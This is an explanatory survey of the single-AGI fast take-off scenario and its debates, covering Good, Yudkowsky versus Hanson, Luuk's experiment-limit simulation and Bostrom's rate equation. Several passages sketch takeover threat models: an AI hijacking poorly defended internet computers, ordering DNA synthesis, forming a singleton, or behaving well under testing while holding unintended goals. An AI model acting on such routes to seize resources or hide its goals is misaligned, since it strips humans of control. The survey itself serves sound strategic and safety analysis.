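# The scenario of a sudden take-off by a single AGI system, and its use in strategic analysis

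## The scenario and the terms it uses

The single-system scenario is one way very advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. One developer, perhaps a company or a government laboratory, builds an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do. Within a short time, usually because the AI helps to improve its own design, it becomes far more capable than every other AI and every human organisation. Few people outside the project know about it. The developers then have to decide what to do with the AI, and their decision determines who holds power in the world afterwards. If they have misjudged the AI's goals, the AI may determine this instead of them.

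The early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014) and the physicist Max Tegmark in *Life 3.0* (2017) each gave a version of this scenario. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo relayed a stock summary he had heard several times, in which a single AI from a single project goes through an "intelligence explosion all by itself" and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The people he heard it from called the scenario very unrealistic. Other analysts share that doubt but still use the scenario as a simplified case for thinking about strategy.

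### AGI, superintelligence, take-off and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but more precise definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight in current use. One requires performance at or above human level on "most economically valuable work". A stricter one requires an AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one.

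Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes that the word can also mean an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book classifies take-offs by duration: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition, under which a take-off is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off in this sense would involve faster growth than the world economy as a whole has ever had. Cotra observes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who use a mild definition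 of AGI date the start of take-off earlier and so expect it to last longer, even where they agree with others about the course of events.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. In the single-system scenario, the developer ends up with the power if alignment succeeds, and the AI does if it fails. Amadori and colleagues find the same split in expert opinion. Proponents of what they call the dominance doctrine believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it, and through it everyone else. Proponents of what they call the extinction doctrine expect AI to progress at much the same pace and differ mainly in expecting the builders to lose control.

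### Speed, continuity, concentration and self-improvement

People often say "fast take-off" and mean several things at once. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, pulls them apart. Take-off, for him, is any passage from one level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, and it may have any or none of these properties:

- It is fast if the passage takes little time.
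- It is discontinuous if the passage goes much faster than an extrapolation of history would have predicted.
- It is concentrated if it leaves one actor or group, possibly the AI itself, with much more powerful AI than anyone else has.
- It is an intelligence explosion if feedback loops, in which AI helps to build better AI, produce explosive growth for at least a while.
- It involves recursive self-improvement if one particular system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

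Many writers use the last term more broadly, for AI that improves AI systems in general, including itself, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Unlike Carlsmith's narrow sense, which fits only the single system in the classic scenario, this broad sense also fits a whole industry whose models help to build their successors.

An invented example shows that these properties need not occur together. Suppose that five companies build AI, and that the best score on some broad test has doubled every four months for six years. Over the next two years the score doubles six more times, from 100 to 6,400, as AI goes from human level to well beyond it. All five companies stay within two months of one another, because they buy the same chips and hire one another's staff. Two years is fast by most standards, but the rise is continuous, since it could have been predicted by extending the earlier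 trend, and five companies share it. If human researchers did the work with ever larger computers, there was no feedback loop either.

Small changes to the story give other combinations. If one of the five is two years ahead throughout, progress is still continuous but is concentrated. If one company finds a trick that takes it from 100 to 6,400 overnight and publishes the trick the next morning, progress is discontinuous but hardly concentrated.

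Strictly speaking, a feedback loop is not a discontinuity. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, points out that each turn of such a loop would be only a little faster than the one before. If the growth became quick enough, people living through it might not care about the difference. A take-off can also look smooth on a chart inside the laboratory and abrupt to everyone outside. On the fast take-off view that Cotra describes, the abilities of AI systems climb rapidly but smoothly for some years while physical technology barely changes. Then technologies that would have taken human scientists centuries arrive within months or even days.

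Writers often treat discontinuity and concentration as one thing. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that tabulates different authors' views, has a column for discontinuity, which it explains as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined. That explanation covers both a sudden jump in capability and its concentration in one project. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, by contrast, has separate entries for whether capability jumps, how fast the economy then grows, and whether many comparable systems share the capability.

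### Measuring a discontinuity

"Faster than expected" needs a unit, and AI Impacts uses years. It asks how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same improvement, then subtracts the time that really passed:

size in years = (new level − last level) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last level

In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time keeps delayed progress from counting as a discontinuity. If nothing happens for a century and the century's expected progress then comes all at once, the discontinuity is zero. AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of more than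 ten years, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. It excludes the first appearance of a new kind of thing, because going from no scooters to one counts as infinitely many years of progress but is not very informative.

Chess programs provide a real example of a sudden jump in performance. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and published their Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses. The top rating rose fairly steadily from 1984 and then jumped. AI Impacts dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. Its later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates it to 2008 and puts it at four years. The leading program's rating rose from 2,935 at the end of 2007 to 3,238 a year later. That gain of 303 points equals 5.3 years of progress at the average rate since 1984, which was about 57 points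 a year. The two estimates probably describe the same jump, with the later one subtracting the year of progress that was expected anyway. Part of the gain came from hardware, because the association also introduced a faster computer, and the average program on the list gained about 120 points at the time.

Years of progress measure how surprising a jump is, not how much power it confers. They compare the jump with the trend before it, so on a steep trend even an enormous jump can count for very little. In the example of the five companies, a 64-fold leap by one of them, four months after its last model, would have been two years of progress in four months. That is a discontinuity of twenty months, well under AI Impacts' threshold. The company would still have a machine 64 times better, by that score, than anything its rivals owned.

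### Decisive strategic advantage, singleton and multipolar outcome

Bostrom's 2014 book calls this power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Amadori and colleagues describe it in military terms, as the ability to neutralise any opponent's defences at low cost and with little risk. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder of such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try to dominate the world, or might try and fail through bad luck.

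Views differ on how large a lead in AI capability is needed for a decisive advantage. On one view, there is a level of capability at which an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone at a lower level, including a rival just one level below. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out an alternative on which no single step up in capability does this. A very advanced AI might then overwhelm a competitor who had only today's systems, but fail to overwhelm one who was slightly behind.

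Another way is to measure the lead in time. Amadori and colleagues report the usual argument that once AI does most of the research that improves AI, the best AI makes the fastest progress, so any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. Kokotajlo, who once argued along similar lines, guessed that a technological lead of thirty years was enough for domination after the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

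Kokotajlo later concluded that this argument was wrong. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. Similarly, a leader that keeps all its discoveries to itself gets further ahead in ideas but not in time. If nine tenths of its new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks sharply as the whole field speeds up. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead.

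A decisive strategic advantage is a position that someone holds at a given moment, whereas a singleton is a lasting state of the world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. A singleton can therefore form by agreement, without anyone ever holding a decisive strategic advantage, and someone who holds such an advantage but never uses it may not create a singleton.

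The opposite case is a multipolar outcome, in which several powers or AI systems stay strong enough to check one another. Humans may not be among them. Carlsmith compares the human position in a world of many competing AI systems to that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the earth is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

### The scenario's assumptions

With these terms the single-system scenario comes down to six assumptions.

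1. A sudden jump: AI capability rises far above its earlier trend in a short time.
2. One leading system: the jump happens in one AGI system, in the hands of one developer, and nobody else has anything comparable.
3. A wide and usable lead: the gap is large enough, lasts long enough and converts into enough real-world power to give a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Secrecy until late: rivals, governments and the public learn of the system too late to respond.
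5. Little chance to correct mistakes: no run of smaller failures comes first, and a serious error in the system's goals cannot be undone.
6. One moment of deployment: the developers face a single decision about whether and how to use the system, and most of what follows depends on it.

Self-improvement is not on the list because it is only one way the jump could happen. The jump might also come from a single insight, if general intelligence turned out to rest on something simple, or from what Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power already in place when someone finds the software to exploit it.

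Only one of the six strictly implies another, because a wide and usable lead requires a leader. A leader need not have such a lead, since a developer could own by far the best AI in the world and still lack the factories, or a way to counter other states' nuclear weapons, that domination would require. Neither a sudden jump nor a single leader implies the other. Two laboratories could make the same jump in the same month, and one developer could pull far ahead without a jump by outspending everyone else for a decade.

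Sources disagree about whether a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump. AI Impacts holds that it arguably does. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists Kokotajlo as expecting the advantage without the jump, but adds that this combination looks unstable, because anyone with the advantage could probably cause a jump soon afterwards. Definitions cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about how leads grow and shrink.

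Secrecy is separate from the scenario's other elements. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is used in widespread products, and when it affects society. Gradual progress could go unseen in the first stage, and a sudden jump could be publicly reported the same day.

The speed of a take-off affects the chance to correct mistakes but does not determine it. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for early cases in which weaker systems try to seize power and people catch them. A gradual rise leaves more time to learn from such cases than a rapid one, but in his view that may not be enough, because capable systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, and because some developers will continue even when they know of the problem. Developers who made a sudden jump might still have time for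 tests if they could tightly limit what the system could access.

AI Impacts thinks that a single moment of deployment arguably also requires a large discontinuity. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost, but its release changes little because it replaces players that are only slightly worse. A release is momentous only when nothing nearly as good is already in use. Even then, the developers need not make one all-or-nothing decision, since they could give the system one task at a time and stop if something went wrong.

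## 1965 to 2013: Yudkowsky's self-improving machine and the debate with Hanson

The idea of a machine that designs better machines is older than the rest of the single-system scenario. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described a mechanism for this in 1959 and called it an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

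### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument is short:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could do the same in their turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
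4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the conclusion, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this condition, but Yudkowsky's later quotation leaves it out. Good was still hopeful. In passages that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, he wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. Good (1962) guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that.

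The weak point is the claim that the improvements continue. A machine could be better at design than every human and still make a smaller improvement each time. If its successor is 10 per cent better, the next machine is 5 per cent better than that, and the gains keep halving, no machine in the series will be more than about 21 per cent better than the original. The missing premise is that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky reports in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis.

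Good also gave no reason why any of this should happen inside one project. His argument would hold just as well for a worldwide industry whose machines all help to design the next generation. Yudkowsky later gave a reason to expect it in a single project.

### A machine that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky began with a machine he called a seed AI, which is weaker than Good's because it need not surpass people at everything. It has to understand its own program well enough to rewrite it, including the parts that do the rewriting. Human programmers build the first version, and the AI builds the later ones.

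He expected the gains to compound because of a pattern he saw in the history of life, which he described in a post collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Natural selection produced dinosaurs and cats, but neither made natural selection work better. The few inventions that did, such as cells and sexual reproduction, are so important that biologists divide the history of life by them. Human technology follows the same pattern. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but people make them with the same brains the first farmers had. Writing and science have improved how people think, but only slightly compared with what redesigning the brain might do. A seed AI would improve its own design, so each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

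Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting interest. If bonds worth 100 pay 10 a year, an owner who keeps the payments in a drawer has 600 after fifty years, while one who uses them to buy more bonds has about 11,700. The return on a constant investment is y = m·t, where m is the rate of return and t is time. Reinvestment gives dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is the exponential curve y = e^(m·t).

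Human knowledge already compounds in this way, so the comparison alone does not show that an AI would do any better. Yudkowsky's further argument was about who does the research. Suppose computers double in speed every two years with human engineers doing the work. Now replace the engineers with software that runs on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, after which the engineers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and all the doublings together take less than four years. The continuous version is

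dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here y is the amount of research completed, measured in human working time, and C depends on the starting point. When t reaches C, y becomes infinite. Yudkowsky did not mean the infinity literally, and expected the curve to hold only as long as human engineers could have kept up their own exponential progress.

He concluded that self-improvement should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his word for an explosive take-off. Progress would continue at a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. One reader objected that m can take any value in the bond equation and that no special value separates slow growth from fast. This is correct, since the equation allows growth of 2 per cent a year as readily as 2 per cent an hour. Yudkowsky answered such doubts by arguing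 that human timescales cover only a small part of the possible range, so a process unlike any before it would probably miss them. But another reader pointed out that the AI would start on a human timescale, because people would do all the early work, possibly for many years, and would keep building its parts for some time afterwards.

*Hard Takeoff* also describes how an AI could speed up without any new insight. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. But it could take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent many legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would also run on the larger stock of hardware. A successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas the brains of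 human ancestors took five million years to grow about fivefold.

Yudkowsky expected the main jump in capability to come when the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. A reader replied that if nothing explosive happened before that point, people might have years or decades of warning. Such warning would undercut the scenario's assumption of secrecy, even if the explosion then came as Yudkowsky described.

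All these gains happen inside the project. The AI can rewrite its program without customers or research partners, and once it has seized a computer, it can defend that computer against other AIs. If the explosion takes weeks and the nearest rival is several months behind, the rival will still be working on its seed AI when the explosion is over. Yudkowsky therefore thought that one small project could overtake the whole world. His argument depends on the explosion being shorter than the project's lead.

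### Returns on reinvested cognitive work

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* turns the keyhole argument into a question about one quantity. Cognitive work can go into better algorithms, faster computers or more computers, which then yield more cognitive work. Yudkowsky calls the size of this yield the return on cognitive reinvestment. He explains it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in the pile would die away if k, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads, was below 1, and grow if k was above 1.

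For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Suppose human programmers make 100 improvements to a seed AI. The AI uses them to find the next batch, uses that batch to find another, and so on.

| New improvements | k = 0.8 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the programmers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Round 1 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Round 2 | 64 | 100 | 144 |
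| Round 3 | 51 | 100 | 173 |
| Round 10 | 11 | 100 | 619 |
| Round 20 | 1 | 100 | 3,834 |
| Round 50 | almost 0 | 100 | 910,044 |
| Total after 50 rounds | 500 | 5,100 | about 5.5 million |

When k is 0.8, the AI multiplies its programmers' work by five and then stops improving, however long it runs. At 1.0 it improves at a steady rate indefinitely, and at 1.2 it improves faster and faster. For values of k below 1, the total number of improvements is 100 ÷ (1 − k), so even at 0.99 the AI eventually stops, though only after 10,000 improvements.

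The table doesn't show how long a round takes. At k = 1.2, the batch size doubles about every four rounds. If each round takes three years because it needs a new chip factory, doubling takes more than eleven years, which is slower than many industries grow today. If each round is a day of rewriting software, doubling takes under four days. Fermi's pile shows the effect of round length. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that are released late. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

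The table also holds k constant, but k could change. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.05 each round as the easy improvements run out, the batches grow from 100 to about 159 and then shrink, although the first three rounds would look like the start of an explosion.

Yudkowsky sets out three positions on the likely value of k. The pessimistic position is that most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so k is below 1 and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. The position he attributes to Hanson is that k is slightly above 1, as it already is for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky himself holds that k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. His evidence is that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from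 *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last.

Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and an AI improving software may face quite different obstacles. He asked each side to write down its curve of returns and state which curves the historical record had already ruled out, but he did not expect anyone to calculate k precisely. Bostrom's book expressed the same trade-off as a simple rate equation the following year, but neither work measured the returns.

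### Hanson's case for a shared take-off

In late 2008 Yudkowsky had debated all this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected its effects to be almost unprecedented. Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, and guessed that the world economy would eventually take between a week and a month to double. They disagreed about whether a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

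Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another, and to keep the results to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could be used to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and these come from a big community of builders and users.

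Suppose a project produces one in every thousand of the innovations it uses and gets the rest from others by buying, hiring or copying. If an AI makes the project's own researchers ten times as productive, it produces ten innovations instead of one but still needs the other 999. If it cuts itself off to protect its secrets, it loses far more than it gains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each technology gave other inventors something to build on.

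Hanson allowed that a single winner sometimes takes everything. Today's form of life, for example, seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. He listed conditions that make this more likely, such as when a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when the first to arrive can seize and defend a prize. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products make it less likely. Farming and industry had many more winners than early life did, which he attributed mainly to information leaking much more easily by then.

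### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of conditions and argued that they put AI on the winner-takes-all side. He thought Engelbart's tools did not improve what mattered most, the brains of Engelbart's team. His own precedent was the evolution of human intelligence. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of human DNA without understanding 95 per cent of what humans do. If minds do not add up in this way, it is a mistake to compare one AI with an economy of billions of people by number.

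The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is a good reply to the head count, but weaker evidence for a sudden jump. *Hard Takeoff* concedes that the two species have been separate long enough for much complex adaptation, so the difference may come from many changes rather than one last missing part. Humans also became dominant slowly by the standards of the single-system scenario, and they relied heavily on passing knowledge to one another, which is Hanson's mechanism.

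Hanson attacked the evolutionary theory. It ranked changes to the process of invention above ordinary inventions, and so seemed to predict that the first humans raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did. But the three increases look similar in size. The theory also seemed to imply that writing was responsible for the rise of farming, although few early farmers could write and writing did little for their crops. Hanson preferred concepts that thousands of economists had tested over decades. Yudkowsky replied that all this testing took place in a world where human brains ran at one speed. He said he would be "downright indignant" if engineers who thought a million times faster made slower progress than human ones. Hanson was not certain of his own extrapolation, and gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

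Yudkowsky answered that AI projects would find it hard to use each other's work, because the more their designs differ, the fewer standards they have in common. A component that improves learning in one system may be useless in another that stores knowledge differently. Projects that want to give their AIs different goals, and see themselves as racing for a single prize, also have reason to keep their discoveries secret, whereas Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists.

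The argument about incompatible parts creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's side. A project that cannot borrow from others must develop everything itself, which a small team can do only if general intelligence depends on a few large ideas. General methods are also easier to copy than components, because a rival can read how a technique works and write its own version. Yudkowsky came close to naming this as the root of the dispute when he asked himself how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". If a few ideas are enough, one team can hold them all, perhaps secretly, but Hanson's economic argument applies if AI needs a vast stock of small improvements and detailed knowledge.

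Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would follow a shared take-off. Hanson expected AIs to preserve the laws and institutions that kept the peace among themselves, and thought it would be far from easy for them to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with no built-in concern for people would find it trivial to agree to exclude slow, defenceless humans, so he did not think a multipolar outcome would protect people.

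The two debated again in person in 2011 without settling the matter. Paul Christiano later pressed Yudkowsky on whether progress would jump at all.

### The limit set by physical experiments

Even a project with no rivals has to find out how the world works. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected in 2008 that an AI could think of many hypotheses but would still have to test them, and gave the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as an example. Hendrik Luuk, a biologist at the drug company Pfizer, develops the point in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026). Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A new drug takes days or weeks to synthesise, weeks or months to test for toxicity and years to try out on patients. Running experiments in parallel does not help much when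 each depends on the result of the last.

Luuk tested the argument with a simulation. An agent searches a set of hypotheses, 100 of them about things that could matter, with useless ones mixed in. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, as in a tree of technologies. Every test takes the same time for a clever agent as for a stupid one. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1: with probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses is productive, the chance of a productive pick is

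β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. When half the hypotheses are productive, their chances are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times faster. As productive hypotheses become rare, its advantage approaches a maximum of nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence and measured how long the agents took to make every available gain.

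| Scenario | Ordinary agent (time units) | Superintelligent agent (time units) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tests, 70% known at the start, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same with 75% duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital: fast tests, 10% known, 90% duds | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with ten approval gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical: tests 100 times slower, 10% known, 90% duds | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
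| Physical with ten approval gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups of 1.8 and 7.5 both come from scenarios with fast tests. Comparing them shows that intelligence helps little when there are few dead ends to avoid. Adding useless hypotheses raises the speed-up to 7.5, but almost entirely by slowing the ordinary agent, since the superintelligent one needs 13 time units instead of 12. Luuk sees a dilemma for believers in a fast take-off, because great intelligence is a large advantage only in a search full of dead ends, and in the physical world such a search also means slow tests.

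In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent keeps nearly all of its ninefold speed advantage but takes more than ninety times as long as in the digital scenario. Because slow experiments delay everyone, they give rivals and governments more time to respond but do not help them keep pace with the leader. The extra time matters a great deal for the single-system scenario. The approval gates, which represent measures such as requiring several people to authorise an action, narrow the gap. In the digital scenario, they make the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long.

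Luuk allows an exception for purely digital domains. An AI that looks for software flaws, breaks into networks or manipulates financial systems can run its tests at computer speed and may face no gates.

The simulation illustrates the argument and is not a measurement. The ceiling of nine follows from the two values of β that Luuk chose, and against an agent with a β of 0.009 the ceiling would be a hundred. Thinking takes no time in the model, so a machine that thinks a million times faster gains no advantage. Luuk argues that the tree of technologies represents self-improvement on a small scale, because some confirmed hypotheses open up many others. But each agent's β stays fixed throughout a run, so the agent never gets better at choosing, as a seed AI is supposed to do. The model also has no competing projects, and Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten later tests.

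Much of a seed AI's early work, rewriting and testing software, falls under the digital exception. The objection is stronger for the later stage, when the AI has to turn its intelligence into physical power. In Yudkowsky's 2013 story, the AI designs proteins and e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver in 72 hours. This takes a few weeks if the designs work almost at once, but 300 days if they need a hundred rounds of trial and error. Yudkowsky thought that people make poor use of the experimental data they already have, so a better mind might need far fewer rounds, but he did not estimate how many.

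A take-off slowed in this way could still be very fast by ordinary standards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century of progress took five years, a lead of eighteen months would equal thirty years of progress at the old rate, which Kokotajlo guessed was once a large enough lead for domination.

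## 2014: Bostrom's route from a fast take-off to a single dominant power

Yudkowsky argued for a single winner by comparing how long the explosion would last with how long a lead the project that started it would have. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made a separate argument about each, then asked what the winner would do with its position. The book is about what follows the arrival of human-level AI and leaves the date open. Bostrom took up questions of timing in a 2026 paper.

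The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Some machine eventually reaches human-level general intelligence.
2. Around that level, improving the machine further is probably not very hard, and the effort going into improving it grows, first because people pile in and later because the machine does the work itself.
3. So the machine probably goes from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years, not decades.
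4. Rival projects are typically a few months to a few years apart.
5. So the leader has a good chance of finishing its take-off far enough ahead to hold a decisive strategic advantage.
6. Whoever holds such an advantage is fairly likely to use it to form a singleton, especially if the holder is an AI.
7. The holder may well be the AI, because good behaviour during testing does not show that it has the goals its developers intended.
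8. Almost any goal gives a superintelligence reasons to protect itself and gather resources, so a singleton run by an AI with the wrong goals would probably be a catastrophe for humans.

Bostrom warned in his preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and he did not rule out a slow take-off.

### Three speeds of take-off

Bostrom's take-off begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools of 2014. It ends when the machine reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, with abilities far above those of all humanity combined. The crossover is the point between the two after which the machine does most of the work of improving itself.

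Bostrom's three take-off speeds differ in what people could do while the take-off was under way. In a slow take-off, over decades or centuries, governments could negotiate treaties, train new experts and try one approach after another. Better plans would replace most of those made beforehand. A moderate take-off, over months or years, would leave time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones, and a small group might keep it secret. In a fast take-off, over minutes, hours or days, people could do little beyond what they had prepared in advance.

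Bostrom conceded that no change this large had ever happened this quickly. The agricultural and industrial revolutions took centuries or at least decades. He still thought a slow take-off improbable, and he organised his reasons around one equation.

### The rate equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom offered no units for any of the three quantities, so the equation can't be used on its own to make forecasts. It is useful for separating the question of how much effort people and machines will put in from the question of how difficult the system will be to improve.

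Recalcitrance can rise or fall as a system improves. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, starts easily with the corners and edges, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when few pieces remain. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low just as AI reaches human level. Researchers might lack one key insight, and finding it might take the AI from well below human level to well above it. An AI might also contain a general reasoning component that contributes nothing while it is worse than the system's specialised methods. Once it overtook them, the whole system would start improving at that component's pace.

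An AI could also improve without better algorithms. One that understood text like a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more hardware for an AI that ran on a personal computer, but not for one that already filled a supercomputer. Bostrom also repeated Yudkowsky's warning that the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein is small, though people see it as wide. An AI might therefore seem stupid for years and then cross the whole human range in a month.

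To see what the equation implies, let I be intelligence and t be time in months, and suppose that a team's steady effort takes 18 months to double the AI's starting level. If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, the AI gains the same amount every month:

I = 1 + t/18

If the AI does the work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, while recalcitrance stays constant at k, growth is exponential:

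dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = e^(t/k)

With k at about 26 months, intelligence doubles every 18 months.

Bostrom's third case has recalcitrance falling as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. Before the crossover, a constant outside effort c then gives dI/dt = c·I, the same exponential curve reached by another route. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals the outside effort, and from then on both count:

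dI/dt = (c + I)·I

Measured in multiples of the crossover level, and with t starting there, the solution is

I = 2^(t/18) ÷ (2 − 2^(t/18))

The denominator reaches zero at 18 months, where intelligence becomes infinite. Bostrom expected physical limits to intervene before then.

| Case | Doubling | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, constant recalcitrance | 18 months | 13.5 years | about 1,500 years |
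| Effort proportional to intelligence, constant recalcitrance | 18 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| Effort from people and AI, falling recalcitrance | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |

Feedback alone does not produce a fast take-off. In the second row, the AI puts all its intelligence into improving itself and still needs fifteen years for a thousandfold gain. A faster take-off requires either falling recalcitrance or a much shorter doubling time. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be seconds if the gains came from rewriting software or using hardware already in place. He presented the curves as illustrations and claimed only that feedback after the crossover tends to speed up a take-off.

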